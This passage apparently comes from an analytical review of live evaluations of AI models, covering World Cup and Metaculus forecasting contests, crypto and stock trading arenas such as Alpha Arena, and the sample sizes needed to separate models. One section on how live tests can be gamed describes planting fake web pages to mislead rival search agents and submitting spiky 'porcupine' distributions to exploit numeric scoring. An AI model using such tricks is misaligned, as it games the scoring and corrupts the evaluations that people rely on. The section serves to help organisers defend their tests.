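Neither test showed that models could beat the bookmakers. In the six-model test, the models averaged 63.9% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for always backing the favourite. The four-model test also compared Brier scores, which here add up the squared errors for all three outcomes. The betting market scored 0.469, and the models scored between 0.471 and 0.483.

The favourite's record differs by four matches between the two tests because they defined the favourite differently. Wang and colleagues used the team favoured by the handicap line (a bookmaker's estimate of the winning margin), while Ding and colleagues used the odds on each result. This four-match difference is far larger than the gap between the models and the favourite in either test. GPT-5.5 also got five more matches right in the four-model test than in the other, even though it had to predict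 earlier and without prepared files. Luck or the different instructions could explain this, but a team that ran only one test would not have seen how much the score could vary.

Probabilities can also show whether models underestimate draws, which single predictions can't. A draw is rarely the most likely result, so even a perfect forecaster would seldom pick it. Wang and colleagues criticise the models for predicting only 8 to 14 draws when 27 matches were drawn. In the four-model test, however, the models gave draws an average probability of about 23%, close to the 26% of matches that were drawn.

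All four models in the smaller test predicted the same result in 92% of matches, and all six in the larger test did so in 76%. A majority vote of the six therefore added little. Claude won the larger test with 897 points, against 813 for the last-placed model, but when Wang and colleagues resampled the matches, it came first only 54% of the time.

Reported accuracy fell from 86.5% in the round of 32 to 8.3% in the semi-finals, where the matches were closest and the models had the most information. But there were only two semi-finals, so 8.3% means one correct prediction out of twelve.

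The bets separated the models more clearly, with returns from −18% for Claude to +10% for Grok. Claude bet against the favourite 58% of the time and lost 24% of the money it staked on those bets. Ding and colleagues say that betting against the market was unprofitable for all four models, but in their own results Grok made 33% on such bets. It placed only five, too few to judge its skill with much confidence. A flat $100 on every favourite would also have returned 10%, because favourites won more often than their odds implied. Grok's overall return may therefore have come just from backing favourites.

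### How live tests can still leak or be gamed

Even in a live test, an agent that responds too late can find the answer. A model with web search can look up the score of a match once it has started, so Wang and colleagues accepted predictions only before kickoff. They also saved every prompt and checked that the files on each team contained only earlier results. An organiser who runs the models needs records like these to prove that the forecasts were made before the matches.

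Copying is harder to prevent, because even if Metaculus hides its Pros' forecasts, a bot may find a similar question on a public prediction market. A ban on using market prices would be hard to enforce and would make the test less realistic, since human forecasters normally check them. Organisers can instead publish the score a bot would get by copying market prices, as Dominus recommends. A model that matches this score is useful only to people who don't have a market price.

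A model's forecasts can correlate highly with market prices even if the model didn't copy them, because an independent forecaster who is usually right will also end up close to an accurate price. Testing the same model with and without access to the price is more informative, and ForecastBench does this with its own simple models.

Agents that search the web are also vulnerable to fake pages. In a tournament with prizes, a developer could publish a false report that a merger had collapsed, let rival bots find it, and delete it after the question closed. The rivals would lose points even though nobody had leaked the outcome. A person might notice that no reputable outlet had reported the story, but a bot may need explicit instructions to check. Ding and colleagues kept the web addresses that each model cited, which at least lets researchers investigate a strange forecast later.

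Bots can use another trick on numeric questions, where a forecaster submits a probability distribution and the score depends on how much probability it puts very close to the true value. Suppose a question asks how many aircraft a company will deliver, and the scoring system divides the range into steps of a quarter of an aircraft. Because the answer must be a whole number, a bot can move probability from the impossible values in between to the whole numbers, which produces a graph with many spikes.

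The true answer then gets four times as much probability as it would from a rival who has the same opinion but submits a smooth curve. This adds 100 × ln 4 = 139 points to the head-to-head score. Over 99 questions, one such gain would raise a team's average by 1.4 points, more than the gap between the Pros and bots in spring 2026.

Metaculus calls these "porcupine" distributions. Bots can submit them automatically, while people have to draw their forecasts on a screen, so when Metaculus notices the problem, it changes the question to accept only whole numbers. It also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range. This protects bots from their worst mistakes, although the screen people use blocks similar forecasts too.

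Early results can mislead too. A question about whether a person will walk on Mars by 2030 can resolve before 2030 only if the answer is yes. If a tournament scores only the questions that have resolved so far, forecasters who lean towards yes will look better at first than they do later. Organisers can reduce this bias by choosing questions that all resolve on a fixed date.

Finally, a live test doesn't prevent selection bias. Preseen had two bots in the spring top ten, and in July three entries from a company called Torchcast led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. Entering several agents is fine, but a buyer who sees only the best score should ask how many the developer entered.

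## Trading competitions

Trading competitions also test agents on events that haven't happened yet, but score them on profit instead of forecast accuracy. The results are easy to follow, but an agent can make or lose money for many reasons besides skill, which makes them hard to interpret.

### How a live contest works

Alpha Arena is the best-known example. In its first season, six language models each traded $10,000 of real money from 18 October to 3 November 2025. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. A trader can buy one to bet on a rise ("go long") or sell one to bet on a fall ("go short"). The contracts also allow leverage, which means holding a position worth more than the money behind it. Nof1, the organiser, describes how the contest ran:

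1. Every two to three minutes, the software sent each model recent prices, trading volumes and technical indicators for six coins, along with the state of its account. The models got no news and couldn't see their earlier decisions.
2. The model chose to buy, sell, hold or close a position. For a new position it also chose the size and leverage, a price at which to take profits and a price at which to cut losses.
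3. The software sent the order to Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, which matched it with another trader and charged a fee.
4. The position closed when the model asked, or automatically when the price reached one of the two limits.
5. The model with the most money at the end won.

With about $10,260 in its account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used leverage to buy bitcoin contracts worth about $67,000. Over the next 16 hours the software prompted it for a decision 443 times, and each time it held. Bitcoin then rose 2.8% to the profit limit, which added about 18% to the account because of the leverage. Claude was up by more than a fifth after two days, but it finished the contest with a large loss.

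Many other contests use paper trading, in which the software records an imaginary purchase at the latest market price. This is cheaper and safer, but it assumes that somebody would have sold at that price. In a real market, the price may move before the order arrives, and the traders most willing to sell often know something the buyer doesn't. These contests can deduct estimates of these costs, but many don't.

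### The first season's results

Two news sites published different final balances:

| Model | Balance from Protos | Balance from ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The first list comes from the gains and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The second comes from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025), which attributes it to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, but adds that the contest's website showed worse figures. The Protos list is probably right, because the organisers said that GPT-5 had lost more than 62%, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. GPT-5's loss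 is 62.7% on the Protos list and 58.7% on ForkLog's. This check covers only GPT-5, so the balances of Claude, Grok and Gemini are less certain.

Which model came first depended on when the competition closed. After nine days DeepSeek had $22,031 and Qwen had $18,014, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. DeepSeek still led on 31 October, with $14,764 to Qwen's $13,121, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, but Qwen won three days later.

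### Could the winner have been lucky?

Comparing a contest winner's return with the expected best of N trials is a quick test of whether luck could explain the win. The best of six equally able traders would be expected to finish about 1.3 standard deviations above the average. On the Protos list, the six models' average return was −28.0%, with a standard deviation of 34.5 percentage points, so Qwen's return of +22.3% was (22.3 + 28.0) / 34.5 = 1.46 standard deviations above the average. On the ForkLog list, it was 1.50 above. Qwen's lead is therefore close to what luck alone would produce.

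If six traders were equally able and their returns followed a bell curve, the winner would finish at least as far ahead as Qwen did in about three contests out of ten. Leverage makes such winners more common, because a trader's gains can exceed 100% but their losses can't. Qwen would have needed a gain of about 79%, with the other five results unchanged, for its lead to be significant at the 5% level.

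The models may still differ in skill, but this contest was too short to show it. Even the average loss of 28% is only about twice its standard error, and that calculation treats the six results as independent, although all six models traded the same coins over the same 17 days.

A blog post, *Zero alpha* (2025), tested for luck by simulating traders who bought and sold the same coins as the models at random, with similar leverage and about as often. When the leading models had roughly doubled their money, a random trader had about a 10% chance of doing as well as the best of them. The post treats this as just short of significant, but the leader was the best of six models. If six random traders were independent, at least one would do that well about 47% of the time.

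### The US-stock season

Nof1 ran a second contest, called season 1.5, from 20 November to 3 December 2025. Eight models traded contracts on US technology stocks and the Nasdaq-100 index under four sets of rules, with $10,000 for each. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026).

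The four versions were a standard prompt, a cautious "monk" prompt, one that told models their rank and asked them to come first, and one that forced them to use high leverage. Lu, in *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a science-fair paper, collected the results of seven models from public trading records. They run to about 12 December, nine days after the official close:

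| Model | Return, standard prompt | Return, cautious prompt | Fees, standard prompt | Fees, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +0.5% | +3.7% | $966 | $298 |
| GPT-5.1 | −19.6% | −12.5% | $907 | $529 |
| Qwen3 Max | −41.4% | −6.8% | $1,299 | $582 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −50.5% | +7.3% | $1,305 | $1,923 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −54.3% | −19.2% | $2,086 | $364 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −57.7% | −10.4% | $2,114 | $1,830 |
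| Gemini 3 Pro | −64.9% | −10.9% | $1,876 | $1,067 |

All seven models did better with the cautious prompt, which asked for less trading and more care with capital. It raised their average return from −41% to −7% on the same stocks, a larger difference than most of the gaps between models. Lower fees account for only about a sixth of the improvement. Most of the rest probably came from smaller positions, although Lu's data doesn't show this directly. The average leverage per position barely changed, but a model can reduce its risk by opening fewer or smaller positions at the same leverage.

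The first season's two winners, Qwen and DeepSeek, lost 41% and 51% with the standard prompt. GPT-5 came last in the first season, but its successor, GPT-5.1, came second among Lu's seven models. However, three of the seven (Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude) had also competed, unchanged, in the first season, and they finished in the same order relative to each other both times, which would happen by chance one time in six.

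The evidence of skill is slightly stronger for Grok 4.20, which made money with both prompts and did best in the version that showed models their rank. But all four versions covered the same two or three weeks and the same few stocks. A model that favours certain positions will tend to win or lose in all four together, so they provide much less evidence than four separate contests would.

### What the research arenas found

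Academic groups have built their own live tests, mostly with more assets or longer periods but without real money. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models on US stocks and the prediction market Polymarket. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, which combines four agent designs with five language models. *Testing AI in the Real World* (HKU Business School, 2026) announced the results of Agentic Trader, in which ten models started with $100,000 each.

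| Test | Length | Markets | Simple strategy for comparison | Best and worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench, stocks | 50 trading days, 2025 | 15 US stocks | None in the main results | +6.3%, +1.8% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | The same 50 days | 10 yes-or-no questions | None in the main results | +20.5%, −57.6% |
| Agent Market Arena | 2 months, 2025 | 2 stocks, 2 cryptocurrencies | Buy and hold | +40.8%, −38.7% (on one asset) |
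| Agentic Trader | 6 weeks, 2026 | Currencies, precious metals, a share index | None in the announcement | +9.9%, −15.1% |

Some tests are even shorter. DeepFund, an earlier arena, covered five US stocks for 24 days, according to Qian and colleagues. The live part of *PortBench* (2026) lasted 12 trading days. *AI-Trader* (2025) differs mainly in that agents receive no prepared summary and have to look everything up with tools, so the test also measures how well they do research.

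All 21 models in LiveTradeBench made money on stocks, which suggests that the market was rising. The table has no row for simply holding the 15 stocks, so it doesn't show whether any model did better than that. GPT-4.1 came first with a return of 6.25%, which is 1.97 standard deviations above the average of the 21 models. This lead is again about what luck would produce, since the best of 21 equally able traders would typically finish about 1.9 standard deviations above the average.

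Agent Market Arena does include a simple buy-and-hold strategy for comparison, and it was hard to beat. Buying and holding Tesla shares returned 46.9% over the two months, more than any of the agents made on Tesla. The best agent made 40.8%, but its Sharpe ratio was slightly higher, at 6.47 against 6.00 for buy-and-hold. Over two months, chance alone gives an annualized Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 2.4, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

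Qian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents "consistently outperform" buy-and-hold strategies. But Jimin Huang, one of the paper's authors, said in an interview for AI Street's *Benchmarking AI Agents in Live Markets* that no current system consistently improves on buying and holding. Huang's statement fits the data better. According to the article, the arena deducts no transaction costs, which inflates the returns of agents that trade every day.

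The paper's other main conclusion is that an agent's design matters more than its language model. Some of the results support this, but one design, TradeAgent, lost 38.7% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On each asset, another design, HedgeFundAgent, had the same return to two decimal places with all five models. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the way it combines the outputs of its many sub-agents. But five models are very unlikely to agree every day for two months, so the software may not have been using their answers at all.

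Agentic Trader's announcement is unclear about which model won. It names Qwen as the most profitable model but later lists Kimi K2.5 as having the highest six-week return. HKU Business School found that frequent trading didn't lead to higher returns. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, while Grok made about 200. The announcement concludes that static benchmarks are no longer sufficient because the best reasoning models weren't the best traders. But each model had only one six-week run, so the trading ranking could be mostly luck, in which case even a good benchmark wouldn't match it.

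### Trading on prediction markets

On a prediction market, unlike a stock market, an agent can't profit just because the whole market went up. A contract on Polymarket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Every "yes" contract has a matching "no", and the two can't both rise. If prices are fair and there are no fees, a trader who chooses at random breaks even on average.

The 21 models in LiveTradeBench did much worse, losing 22% on average. Only four made money. GPT-4.1 lost 34% despite doing best on stocks. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's Sharpe ratios in the two markets.

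These losses are weaker evidence of bad judgment than they seem, because there were only ten questions at a time and the models often made the same bet. For example, most of them switched from "no" to "yes" on 13 October on whether Russia and Ukraine would agree to a ceasefire in 2025, and didn't profit from it. A few shared mistakes like this can make 21 results look much worse than random betting.

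Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents were guessing, by recalculating their returns as if each decision had taken effect several days late. Delay shouldn't affect the returns of an agent that trades at random. On Polymarket it lowered returns by about 2 percentage points, which suggests that the agents made some use of the news. On stocks, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03 points. They conclude that the agents aren't acting randomly in either market, but the stock result gives little support for this.

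### Claims of profit by startups

Companies that sell trading products run many of the contests. Nof1, for instance, sells a system that lets ordinary investors build trading agents. Intelligent Alpha, which runs a fund that relies on language models, publishes a benchmark of how well these models predict company earnings. The company reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025.

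That figure comes from the company itself, and it was the best result so far on a benchmark with ten models, so selection bias may have raised it. It also needs to be compared with a simple baseline. If two thirds of companies moved in the same direction that quarter, a forecaster who always named that direction would have done nearly as well. Correct earnings predictions also don't guarantee trading profits, because share prices may already reflect them.

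A profitable winner is also weak evidence on its own. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 arenas, and every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two, according to ThinkAdvisor. However, public contests could underestimate what the best private systems can do, because companies with a real edge might keep it secret. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that the public won't hear about successful trading agents for a while.

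### Why return is a poor measure of skill

An agent's return depends heavily on how much of its money is in stocks. In Wang's replay of 2022, all six models lost less than a fund tracking the S&P 500, which fell 18.6%. But on an average day they had only 44% of their money in stocks, so their smaller losses are not clear evidence of skill. In the replay of 2020, the models also held plenty of cash, but at the wrong times. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February and only 14% at its low in March, so they missed much of the recovery.

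Leverage affects the ranking even when nobody has any skill. Suppose six traders without skill compete. Five have returns with a standard deviation of 10%, and the sixth uses leverage to raise its own to 40%. The sixth trader wins about 39% of the time, compared with 17% if all six took the same risk. It also comes last about 39% of the time, but people remember the winner. A contest that rewards only first place therefore encourages traders to take more risk.

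Fees can shrink the profit from a good decision or turn it into a loss. Qwen made $2,232 in the first season of Alpha Arena after paying $1,654 in fees, according to Protos. Without the fees, its profit would have been about $3,900. Leverage increases fees because exchanges charge them on the whole position. For example, at a fee of 0.05%, opening and closing Claude's $67,000 bitcoin position would cost about $68, or 0.7% of its account.

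The prompt also affects results, as the cautious version in the US-stock season showed. Before the first season, fees were consuming the models' profits, so Nof1 changed its prompt to call for fewer, larger trades and introduce leverage. A different organiser might have written a more cautious prompt and got different returns from the same models, so a contest's ranking applies to the models only with the instructions they were given.

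### Separating exposure from alpha

The usual remedy is to subtract the return that market exposure explains. If an agent's beta is β, the expected return is the return on cash plus β times the market's return above cash. Alpha is whatever remains. Suppose the market returns 12% and cash returns 1%:

| | Return | Beta | Return explained by exposure | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 9% | 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6.5% | +2.5% |
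| Aggressive agent | 14% | 1.5 | 1 + 1.5 × 11 = 17.5% | −3.5% |

The aggressive agent wins the contest, although the cautious agent has the higher alpha. That difference in alpha could still be luck, so alpha also needs a margin of error.

Researchers usually estimate beta by comparing an agent's returns with the market's, but this works badly in a short contest. Lu calculated a beta of about −3.2 for DeepSeek's portfolio from four weekly returns. The 95% interval runs from roughly −16 to +9, so the estimate doesn't show whether the portfolio tended to move with the market or against it.

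An organiser can do better by using the agent's actual positions. If an agent with $10,000 holds $30,000 of long positions and $10,000 of short ones, its net exposure is twice its capital. If the market then falls 1% in an hour, that exposure accounts for a loss of about 2% of its capital, assuming the stocks move with the market. Adding up these amounts over the contest estimates how much of the agent's return came from market moves, even if the agent keeps switching between long and short.

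The other part of the remedy is to compare each decision with random choices, as Wang did:

1. Record what the agent bought, how much, with what leverage and for how long.
2. Replace the chosen stock with a random one from the same list, and leave everything else unchanged, including fees.
3. Repeat this many times and note what percentage of the random choices did worse than the agent's.
4. Average the percentages over all the agent's decisions. An agent with no skill at picking stocks should average about 50%.

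Because the random trades take the same risk, leverage can't improve the score. Keeping the stock and choosing a random starting time would test the agent's timing in the same way. This method also provides more data than one final return. Grok 4.20 made 158 trades in the contest where models knew their rank, though trades that overlap or involve similar stocks provide less evidence than independent ones.

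Alpha Arena's first season offered little to test in this way. It included only six coins, and cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, so most of a model's result depended on whether it bet on a rise or a fall and how much it bet.

### The case for real money

Nof1 acknowledges many of these limits, including the short period, the small sample and the effect of its prompt. It argues that real trading is still worthwhile because it involves actual orders, fees and opponents, and because anybody can check the trades on Hyperliquid's public records, which prevents organisers from secretly changing a bad result.

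Trading costs give this argument its strongest support. In early runs, the models kept taking profits smaller than the fees. A simulated contest that ignored fees could have ranked those models highly. Costs can also change the models' ranking, since some trade far more than others. Under one prompt in the US-stock season, Qwen traded 1,418 times, about nine times as often as Grok 4.20. Xu and colleagues could assess cost reporting in 14 trading-agent studies, none of which reported costs fully.

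Live trading also exposed practical faults. Several models misread price lists that ran from newest to oldest, even when the prompt explained the order. Some hesitated when the prompt used two names for the same pool of money. One Qwen model set a profit target of 0.5%, miscalculated the matching price, detected the mistake and then held the position instead of taking the profit. These faults are useful to know about before giving an agent an account, but a replay or a paper-trading contest could also reveal them.

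The models' trading styles may be the most dependable result, since each model made thousands of decisions. Nof1 found that in the first season Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. Azhang described a similar difference between Claude and Gemini in the stock season. A firm could use these differences to decide which limits to set for each model, even without knowing which model is most profitable.

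Trading with $10,000 reveals little about execution. An order of that size hardly moves the price in a busy market, so a paper test with realistic fees and delays would probably give similar results. A large fund would also push prices up as it bought and down as it sold, and neither kind of contest measures that added cost at this scale.

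## How long a live test must run and what it costs

Seventeen days of trading were too few to separate six models in Alpha Arena. One formula gives a rough idea of how long a trading contest needs to be, and it works equally well for forecasting tournaments and static benchmarks:

n = (2.80 × σ / δ)²

Here δ is the true difference the tester hopes to detect, σ is the standard deviation of a single observation, and n is the number of independent observations needed. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the usual two-sided 5% test. If the true difference is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, the result has an 80% chance of passing. This chance is called the power of the test.

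People often leave out the 0.84, the term that gives a test 80% power. If a test is only just big enough for the expected difference to be significant, it will miss a real difference of that size about half the time. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, treats such a test as only half the size it needs to be.

| Test | True difference | Difference per observation, in standard deviations | Observations for 80% power | Time |
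|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Sharpe ratio of 0.6 instead of 0 | 0.038 per trading day | 5,500 days | 22 years |
| Forecasting | 1.25 head-to-head points | 0.069 per question | 1,650 questions | Nearly 6 years at FutureEval's pace |
| Static benchmark | 2 percentage points | 0.063 per task | 1,960 tasks | One run |

In these examples, a forecasting question provides about as much evidence as a benchmark task. The benchmark is faster because an agent can attempt all 1,960 tasks at once, while forecasters have to wait for 1,650 events to happen.

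### Trading returns

The t-statistic for a trading record is roughly the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. Gencay uses this to calculate that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years for its expected t-statistic to reach 2. The actual t-statistic has only about an even chance of being that high by then. Raising the chance to 80% takes 22 years, or about eight years if the true Sharpe ratio is 1 and two years if it is 2.

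The calculation assumes that returns on different days are independent, that the strategy's edge never changes, and that nobody picked the strategy from a larger group. A strategy chosen as the best of a group needs an even longer test, because it must beat a threshold higher than zero.

One of Gencay's reference strategies shows how slow this is. It held each of 39 funds only while the fund's price was trending upward, a pattern finance researchers have documented for decades. The strategy gained 55% over nine held-out years, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, but its t-statistic was only about 1.5.

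### Forecasting questions

The forecasting figure comes from the spring 2026 contest between Metaculus's professional forecasters (the Pros) and its bot team. The 95% interval for the average gap, −4.87 to 2.37, extends 3.62 points on either side of the average. With 99 questions, this distance equals 1.98 standard errors, so one standard error is 1.82 points. Multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question.

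If the true gap is 1.25 points, the test needs (2.80 × 18.15 / 1.25)², or about 1,650 questions. The tournament runs three times a year, according to Metaculus (2026), so at 99 questions per season the test would take 17 seasons, or nearly six years.

The standard deviation could easily be higher in another season. The interval from Q2 2025, −28.6 to −11.4 on 93 questions, implies a standard deviation of about 42 points per question, and detecting the same gap would then take about 8,800 questions. The standard deviation probably fell after that because the two teams' forecasts became more alike. The calculation also assumes that the true gap equals the observed 1.25 points, but it could be zero or several times larger.

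Few buyers would care about a gap of 1.25 points. A single season of 99 questions has 80% power to detect a gap of about 5 points.

Testing forecasting takes many questions because the ideal answer is a probability, but each question resolves only as yes or no. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of distinguishing a correct 70% forecast from a mistaken 60% one. The better forecaster's Brier score is lower by 0.01 on average, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.092. Detecting the 0.01 difference takes about 660 questions, even though one forecaster gives the exact probability every time and the other is always ten points off.

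FutureSearch, the company where Bosse and colleagues work, had similar trouble in a large real comparison of nine agents on 1,430 shared questions. It found significant differences in 22 of the 36 pairs. Claude Opus 5 was clearly ahead, but the next four agents had Brier scores within 0.004 of each other, and the differences among them weren't significant.

### Benchmark tasks

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that when two models attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails help show which is better. If the models disagree on a share d of the tasks, σ is about √d. With 10% disagreement and a two-point gap, n is 2.80² × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 1,960 tasks. The models would disagree on 196 of these, with the better model typically solving 118 and the other 78.

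The 10% is an assumption, and closely related systems often disagree less. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing requests in twelve languages, the top five systems disagreed on 3.6% of items on average. At that rate, about 710 tasks would be enough to detect a two-point gap. PolyRoute's main test has only 322 tasks, too few to reliably detect even the 2.8-point gap that was the largest among the five. If two models disagree on 25% of tasks, detecting a two-point gap would take 4,900 tasks.

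Many agent benchmarks are far smaller. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) uses 60 tasks per benchmark. If a change to an agent only turns failures into successes, it must fix at least six tasks to be significant, because five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With 60 tasks, a change that truly fixes 5% of tasks would reach six only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take 157 tasks. The paper gives ten percentage points as the smallest effect that 60 tasks can detect, but that is the smallest observed gap that can be significant. A true ten-point improvement would be missed about 44% of the time.

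### Getting more from the same test

Testing two agents on the same questions is the cheapest way to gain statistical power. An unusually hard question lowers both scores and barely affects the difference between them. Kotawala compared five models on four public benchmarks (40 comparisons) and found that using the same questions typically cut the number needed by a factor of 2.15. In a live test, this method works only if the agents forecast the same events at the same time. The bots and Pros in FutureEval did, but ForecastBench's superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so agents tested since then can't be paired with them.

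A paired test can end up with about half the questions it needs if the planner doesn't check what the sample-size calculator assumes. For models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30, the test needs 1,028 questions, but Kotawala found that three of five common formulas and tools lead to 515 if the user makes the obvious adjustment for pairing.

Repeated runs also help, but they average out only the randomness in a model's answers, not the luck of which questions are on the test (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Miller's example has two models and 198 questions. Each model's chances of solving the questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. The smallest detectable gap between the models is 12.9 points with one run each and 6.8 points with ten. Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 because of an arithmetic slip in one variance.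 Even unlimited runs couldn't reduce the detectable gap below 5.7 points.

In trading, too, running an agent in five accounts at once would average out its own randomness, which made two runs of one model end 5.2 points apart in Wang's replay. But all five accounts would trade in the same market, so they would probably all benefit from the same lucky month.

Comparing each trade with random picks, as Wang did, requires a much shorter test than comparing final balances. If an agent's picks beat 53% of random ones on average, instead of the 50% expected by chance, detecting the difference takes roughly 730 independent trades, because percentiles have a standard deviation of about 29. Grok 4.20 made 158 trades in one contest, so about five contests might be enough.

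Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, had a language model use live web search to score about 1,000 US stocks every trading day from April 2025. By January 2026 it had made about 155,000 predictions. The 20 top-ranked stocks gained about 50%, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, while the index gained 26%. After adjusting for exposure to the market and common styles of stock, the remaining return had a t-statistic of 2.46, which is statistically significant after only nine months.

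But much of that speed comes from the very high Sharpe ratio. A portfolio with a ratio of 0.6 would still have needed decades of testing, however many stocks the model scored. The model also failed to identify stocks that would do badly, and including more than the top 20 quickly weakened the result. If Chen and Pu chose the number 20 after seeing the returns, the t-statistic needs a correction for selection.

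### Correlated questions

The formula for n counts independent observations, and related questions each provide less information. If questions come in groups of m, and scores within a group have a correlation of r, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many questions. For example, 1,000 questions in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much information as 208 independent ones.

Large groups of related questions can greatly increase the number of questions a test needs, even when the correlation within each group is tiny. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala calculated that 432 independent questions would be enough to separate the fourth- and fifth-ranked models, which were 6.6 points apart. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but because each subject had about 859 questions, the requirement rose to 13,621,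 more than the benchmark contains. The larger figure applies only if the buyer also cares about subjects outside these 14.

Miller found a similar effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the usual standard errors in language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, the test needs four times as many questions as its designer thinks to reach the intended precision.

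Live forecasting questions are often related because one event settles several of them. ForecastBench (2025) originally required about 11,250 forecasts from each model per round. Most of these were forecasts of the same data at up to eight future dates, or of combinations of two questions, such as "A happens and B doesn't". The outcomes of A and B settle all four combinations. Metaculus gives some related questions a lower weight for this reason.

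An average can also depend heavily on a small part of the data. Dominus points out that the superforecasters' overall ForecastBench score gives 57 market questions the same total weight as 521 dataset questions. If both types are equally noisy, the overall score from all 578 questions is only about as precise as one from 205 equally weighted questions.

### The earnings-announcement benchmark

Waiting longer isn't the only way to collect independent events. A tester can also choose something that happens often. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, built a live benchmark around company earnings announcements, of which there are more than 2,000 in a typical US quarter. It works as follows:

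1. A company announces its results and holds a call with investors.
2. The AI system reads the transcript of the call, or a summary, and predicts how the share price will react.
3. The researchers measure the share's return over a short window, such as one day, and subtract the part that market-wide movements explain.
4. They calculate how much of the variation in these returns the predictions explain (R²), together with the earnings surprise, which is the gap between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts.

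Koijen and Levy chose a live test partly because a backtest can contain look-ahead even if the model has never read about the future. A model trained only on text from before 2015 would still use the transformer architecture, which nobody published until 2017, so no investor in 2015 could have traded with it. They also expect prices to adjust as more investors adopt AI, so the edge that a 22-year trading test is meant to measure is unlikely to last that long.

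*Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs* (LeCompte, 2026) reports the first results, which cover 1,849 announcements from the last quarter of 2025. The earnings surprise alone explained about 8% of the variation in returns. Adding a language model's reading of the full transcript raised this to between 11% and 16%, depending on the model, and the best optimised system reached nearly 20%. Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves* gives lower figures, 5% for the surprise and 17% for the best models, but also quotes Koijen giving 8% and 20%.

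Optimising the systems by rewriting the prompt to address the model's mistakes cut the average squared error by about 30% but hardly changed R². It mostly corrected the model's tendency to predict that good results would raise the share price. Lowering every prediction by the same amount reduces the error without making the model better at distinguishing good announcements from bad ones. The other optimisation method, which built up a rulebook of lessons from past announcements, raised R² to between 17% and 19% for Claude Opus 4.5.

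With this many events, one quarter is enough for a clear answer. If the announcements were independent, a rise in R² from 8% to 17% would have a t-statistic of about 14. They aren't fully independent, because they cluster in a few weeks and companies in the same industry often move together. But even if they counted as only a tenth as many independent events, the t-statistic would be about 4.5.

Ranking similar systems is harder, because each R² has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. An open competition on the same task, sponsored by the trading firm Optiver, began in July 2026 and soon had more than 40 active entries. Three months of results will probably separate the best entries from the worst but leave the order near the top uncertain.

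A high R² on the benchmark also doesn't mean that an investor could have made money. The systems explain a price reaction using the announcement that caused it, and part of the move may be over before anyone can finish reading the transcript.

### What each kind of test costs

FutureEval's main tournament offers $50,000 in prizes per season. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* lists a pool of $58,000, perhaps because it includes a smaller fortnightly contest. OpenAI and Anthropic cover some of the entrants' costs by donating credits for model calls. At $50,000 a season, the 17 seasons needed to detect a gap of 1.25 points would cost $850,000 in prizes.

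Comparing agents with human forecasters is expensive too. Ten Pros each answering 1,650 questions would make 16,500 forecasts. At half an hour per forecast and $50 an hour, their pay would come to about $410,000. A company that only wants to compare two of its own agents doesn't need to pay for prizes or Pros.

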